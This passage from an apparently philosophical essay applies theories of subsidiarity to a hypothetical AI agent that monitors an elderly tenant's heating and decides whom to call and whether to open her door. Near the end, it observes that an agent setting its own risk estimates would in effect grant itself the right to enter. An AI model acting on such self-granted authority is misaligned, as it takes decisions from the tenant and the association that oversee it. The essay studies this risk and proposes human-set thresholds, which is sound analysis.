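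The second reading is better for a competent adult in her own home. It would not have suited the hungry six-year-old, who could not judge her own interests. It also would not suit Mrs Ellis if her speech was slurred and she thought it was August, because she might then be too cold to decide anything. Simple reversion gives her refusal no special weight. A defender could say that nobody has a duty to give unwanted help, but that would add another condition to the simple rule.

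### Five traditions and one door key

Andreas Follesdal's work raises the more general objection that "subsidiarity" refers to several conflicting rules. He and Muñiz Fraticelli compare five traditions, arranged roughly from the one that gives local bodies the most authority to the one that gives them the least. The conflict is easier to see in a standing question than in an emergency, so the last column shows how each tradition would decide who should control the electronic key to Mrs Ellis's door.

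| Tradition | Main idea | Who would probably control the key |
|---|---|---|
| Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist thinker of the early 1600s | Communities cooperate by consent and are otherwise immune from interference | Nobody outside the flat, unless tenants, association and city all agree |
| American confederalists | Small units need vetoes to protect people from tyranny | The association, with a veto for tenants |
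| Economic federalism | Whoever can provide a shared benefit most efficiently should do so | Probably the agent |
| Catholic personalism | Society should help people to develop, and the state must act when they suffer | The family, with the city in reserve |
| Liberal contractualism | People need some control over the institutions that shape their lives | Whoever the tenants choose under rules they helped to write |

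The traditions also differ over who may interpret the rule. Althusius and the confederalists give the smaller units a veto, while the Catholic version may leave interpretation to the centre. Both choices have drawbacks, as Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli point out about Canada. The lower units may disagree so deeply that nothing happens, while the higher unit may impose its own contested view on the rest.

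In his 2025 book, Follesdal concludes that the versions of subsidiarity allocate authority very differently, and that they become specific only when someone supplies the ultimate objectives. He prefers versions that promote the interests of persons to those that mainly protect local bodies from interference. The latter lack what he calls "quality control", because they ignore how those bodies treat the people inside them. But he concedes that the versions he prefers support subsidiarity less strongly.

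This objection matters less in the flat than in a constitution. Nearly everyone would accept the aim of keeping Mrs Ellis alive and in charge of her own home, and probably none of the five traditions would forbid an ambulance for an unconscious tenant. They disagree about the key. The people involved can settle that before winter, but they do have to settle it, because subsidiarity doesn't specify how long a silence counts as failure. Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, objects that the principle assumes a neutral way to tell when a local body should decide and when the state should, although this is exactly what people dispute. The welfare service might say that it has not failed because its target is to reply by morning, while the association might regard half an hour of silence as failure.

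Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, takes the objection further. He argues that any plausible allocation of powers rests on the values behind subsidiarity, such as democracy and the use of local knowledge, so the principle itself adds nothing. It may even mislead people when those values do not favour the local body. One of his examples is a province-owned park in a city, visited mostly by people from the suburbs. If the government wants to close the park during an epidemic, it is unclear who is "most affected" and should decide. Mrs Ellis's flat raises a similar problem. An old electric heater might keep her warm but could also set fire to the flat upstairs, so the neighbours have a claim too.

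According to Da Silva and Weinstock, Follesdal accepts much of the criticism of subsidiarity but argues that it can still guide how people use and review authority that somebody has already allocated. The association is in roughly that situation, since the landlord, the city and the tenants each have their roles but lack a procedure for emergencies. An ordered list of steps specifies whom a program should call at 11 pm, which "Respect her liberty" does not. Da Silva could correctly reply that nobody needs to call the list "subsidiarity".

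### Why start with the nearest helper?

The political theorist Trevor Latimer rejects the presumption for the lower level altogether. His 2018 article "Against Subsidiarity" examined arguments from efficiency, democracy and liberty. *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* reports that none of them seems to establish a general presumption. For example, an argument can show that a city should run its own parks without showing that cities should run everything unless someone proves otherwise.

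Latimer later wrote a book against localism, which he defines as the belief that people should make decisions locally or more locally. In a passage quoted in Regina Munch's review for America Magazine, he says the appropriate organisations are "the best ones for the job", meaning those that make people's lives go better. He accepts that each citizen has more influence in a small community, but says the community can do less. A welfare service with one telephone line at night is an example. On his view, the agent should call whoever is most likely to get Mrs Ellis warm, whether that is her daughter or a stranger.

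The people closest to a problem can also do harm. Latimer, interviewed in Stewart's *Small Isn't Beautiful?* (2024), quoted Franklin Roosevelt's remark that people had often preferred "the master far away" to the cruelty of a smaller one nearby. For example, a daughter who wants her mother to give up the flat might have reason to leave the boiler broken.

Defenders of the local reply that small bodies do less damage when they fail. *Big Isn't Beautiful Either*, a review in Law & Liberty, treats a corrupt county road commissioner as far less worrying than a foolish president. This is a strong point about the agent, which could unlock hundreds of doors in one night if it misread a fault that affected every thermostat, whereas the daughter can make a mistake in only one flat. Latimer answers in the interview that local failure brings its own cruelty and that he sees no good ground for assuming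 it is the lesser evil. Small failures can also add up, since 200 tenants stay cold if their relatives each decide to wait until morning.

Munch objects that Latimer does not explain how to tell whose life is going well and treats the character of people's relationships as incidental. Mrs Ellis might well prefer a slow visit from her daughter to a quick one from an engineer, and a measure that recorded only the flat's temperature would miss this.

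Expecting families to help first also burdens them. The chapter from E-International Relations warns that stressing the responsibility of smaller units can relieve the state of providing for people. Follesdal reports an argument that Confucian ideas about the family still influence some East Asian welfare systems, where governments have used them to justify low public provision. If the daughter comes every time the boiler fails, the city has less reason to answer calls about it, which would hurt tenants without children most.

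Latimer seems largely right about everyone except Mrs Ellis. Living nearby does not give the daughter a better claim than the caretaker, and a sensible list would start with whoever Mrs Ellis trusts and can reach. But the agent should speak to her before either of them because the flat is her home, whether or not she is the best judge of boilers. Latimer has also softened his position. He told Stewart that he accepts local decision-making in some cases, and according to Da Silva he has suggested a version of subsidiarity in which people without a voice could make a formal claim to be heard. Tenants could use such a right to help write the agent's instructions.

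### What waiting costs

Working through a list takes time, and a person can die while a program waits for someone to pick up the phone. How serious this is depends on the numbers, which are invented here. Say that the association treats 10°C as dangerous. Mrs Ellis's flat will reach that temperature at 1.30 am. If an ambulance takes 40 minutes and the association wants a margin of 20, the latest time to call is

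latest call = time of danger − travel time − margin = 1.30 − 0.40 − 0.20 = 12.30 am.

At 11 pm, the agent has an hour and a half. It could give Mrs Ellis five minutes to answer, her daughter 15, the caretaker 20 and the duty officer 20, and still finish at midnight. But if the flat had already been at 12°C at 11 pm, it would have reached 10°C at midnight, and the agent would have had to call the ambulance at once.

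The agent could also follow the order of priority without ringing people one at a time. After five minutes without an answer from Mrs Ellis, it could ring the other three at the same time and know by 11.25 whether any of them could come. If several said yes, it could send the person highest on her list and tell the others to stay at home. Under simple reversion, they would have to sort that out themselves.

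The harder problem is that temperature may be the wrong clock. If Mrs Ellis has fallen and broken her hip, the danger began when she fell. The agent doesn't know this, so it has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that she is in immediate danger, *h* the extra harm from waiting if she is, and *c* the harm from acting needlessly if she isn't. Acting now is better when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

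If *p* is one in twenty, the agent should act only if *h* is more than 19 times *c*. A needless call to her daughter does so little harm that calling easily meets this condition, but sending a stranger into her bedroom at night may not. If she then fails to answer repeated calls through the speaker and *p* rises to one in four, *h* only has to be more than three times *c*, which makes an ambulance much easier to justify.

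This is a good answer to the objection about delay, because lighter steps usually come first when trying them does little harm, and the agent can skip them when the danger is high. English child-care law makes a similar exception for urgent cases. But a defender of simple reversion can make the same calculation, since it depends only on consequences. The calculation leaves out authority. If the agent estimates both *p* and *h* itself, it in effect decides its own right to enter, and a program built to avoid missing emergencies will tend to estimate them high. The association's staff should set the thresholds with the tenants and check them against what the agent found on earlier nights.

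### Is the agent a body or a tool?

The final objection is that subsidiarity ranks bodies such as families and cities, and an AI agent may not be a body at all. On this view, the association is the one stepping in, and the agent is part of its equipment, like the alarm cord, so it has no rank of its own in relation to the city.

The words "higher" and "lower" don't fit this case well, because the agent knows more about the temperature of Mrs Ellis's flat than the city does but has no authority over the city. In *Theorizing subsidiarity*, the legal scholar Maria Cahill (2017) proposes the terms "primary" and "subsidiary" units instead. These fit better because Mrs Ellis is primary in her own home and everyone else is subsidiary, regardless of size or intelligence. An outside helper can be subsidiary without ranking above anybody.

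Even so, the agent would not be a unit with its own claim to authority. In Da Silva's account of disputes between states and other groups, the first step is to establish that a group has a valid claim, which requires that it need the authority to protect its members' interests. If it does, the next questions are how far the claim extends, whether the group can do what justifies it, and whether another group would do better. A tenants' association could pass the first step, but the agent fails it because it has no members, and skill at the later steps can't make up for that. Rost's AI above governments is different because a constitution would give it a defined office, which the agent monitoring the boilers doesn't have.

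Calling the agent a tool establishes that the association is responsible, but not how the agent should behave when everyone at the association is asleep. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) distinguishes agents that follow directives from agents that reason, plan and delegate independently. The housing agent can be either, depending on its instructions. If the association tells it to ring three numbers in order when a flat falls below 15°C, it works much like an alarm. If the association tells it to "keep tenants safe", it decides whom to call, when to give up on them and whether to open the door. Rules for stepping in are meant to control these decisions, so the association needs to limit them even though the agent acts under the association's authority.

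The company that made the model adds another level, which Pope Leo would place at the top. The company limits the model's contact with outsiders, and those limits may change with the next version. As a result, the agent could stop at the third step of the association's list during a winter emergency. The association can reduce that risk by testing the whole list before winter, including a real call to the duty officer's number, and by giving Mrs Ellis an alarm cord that works without the agent.
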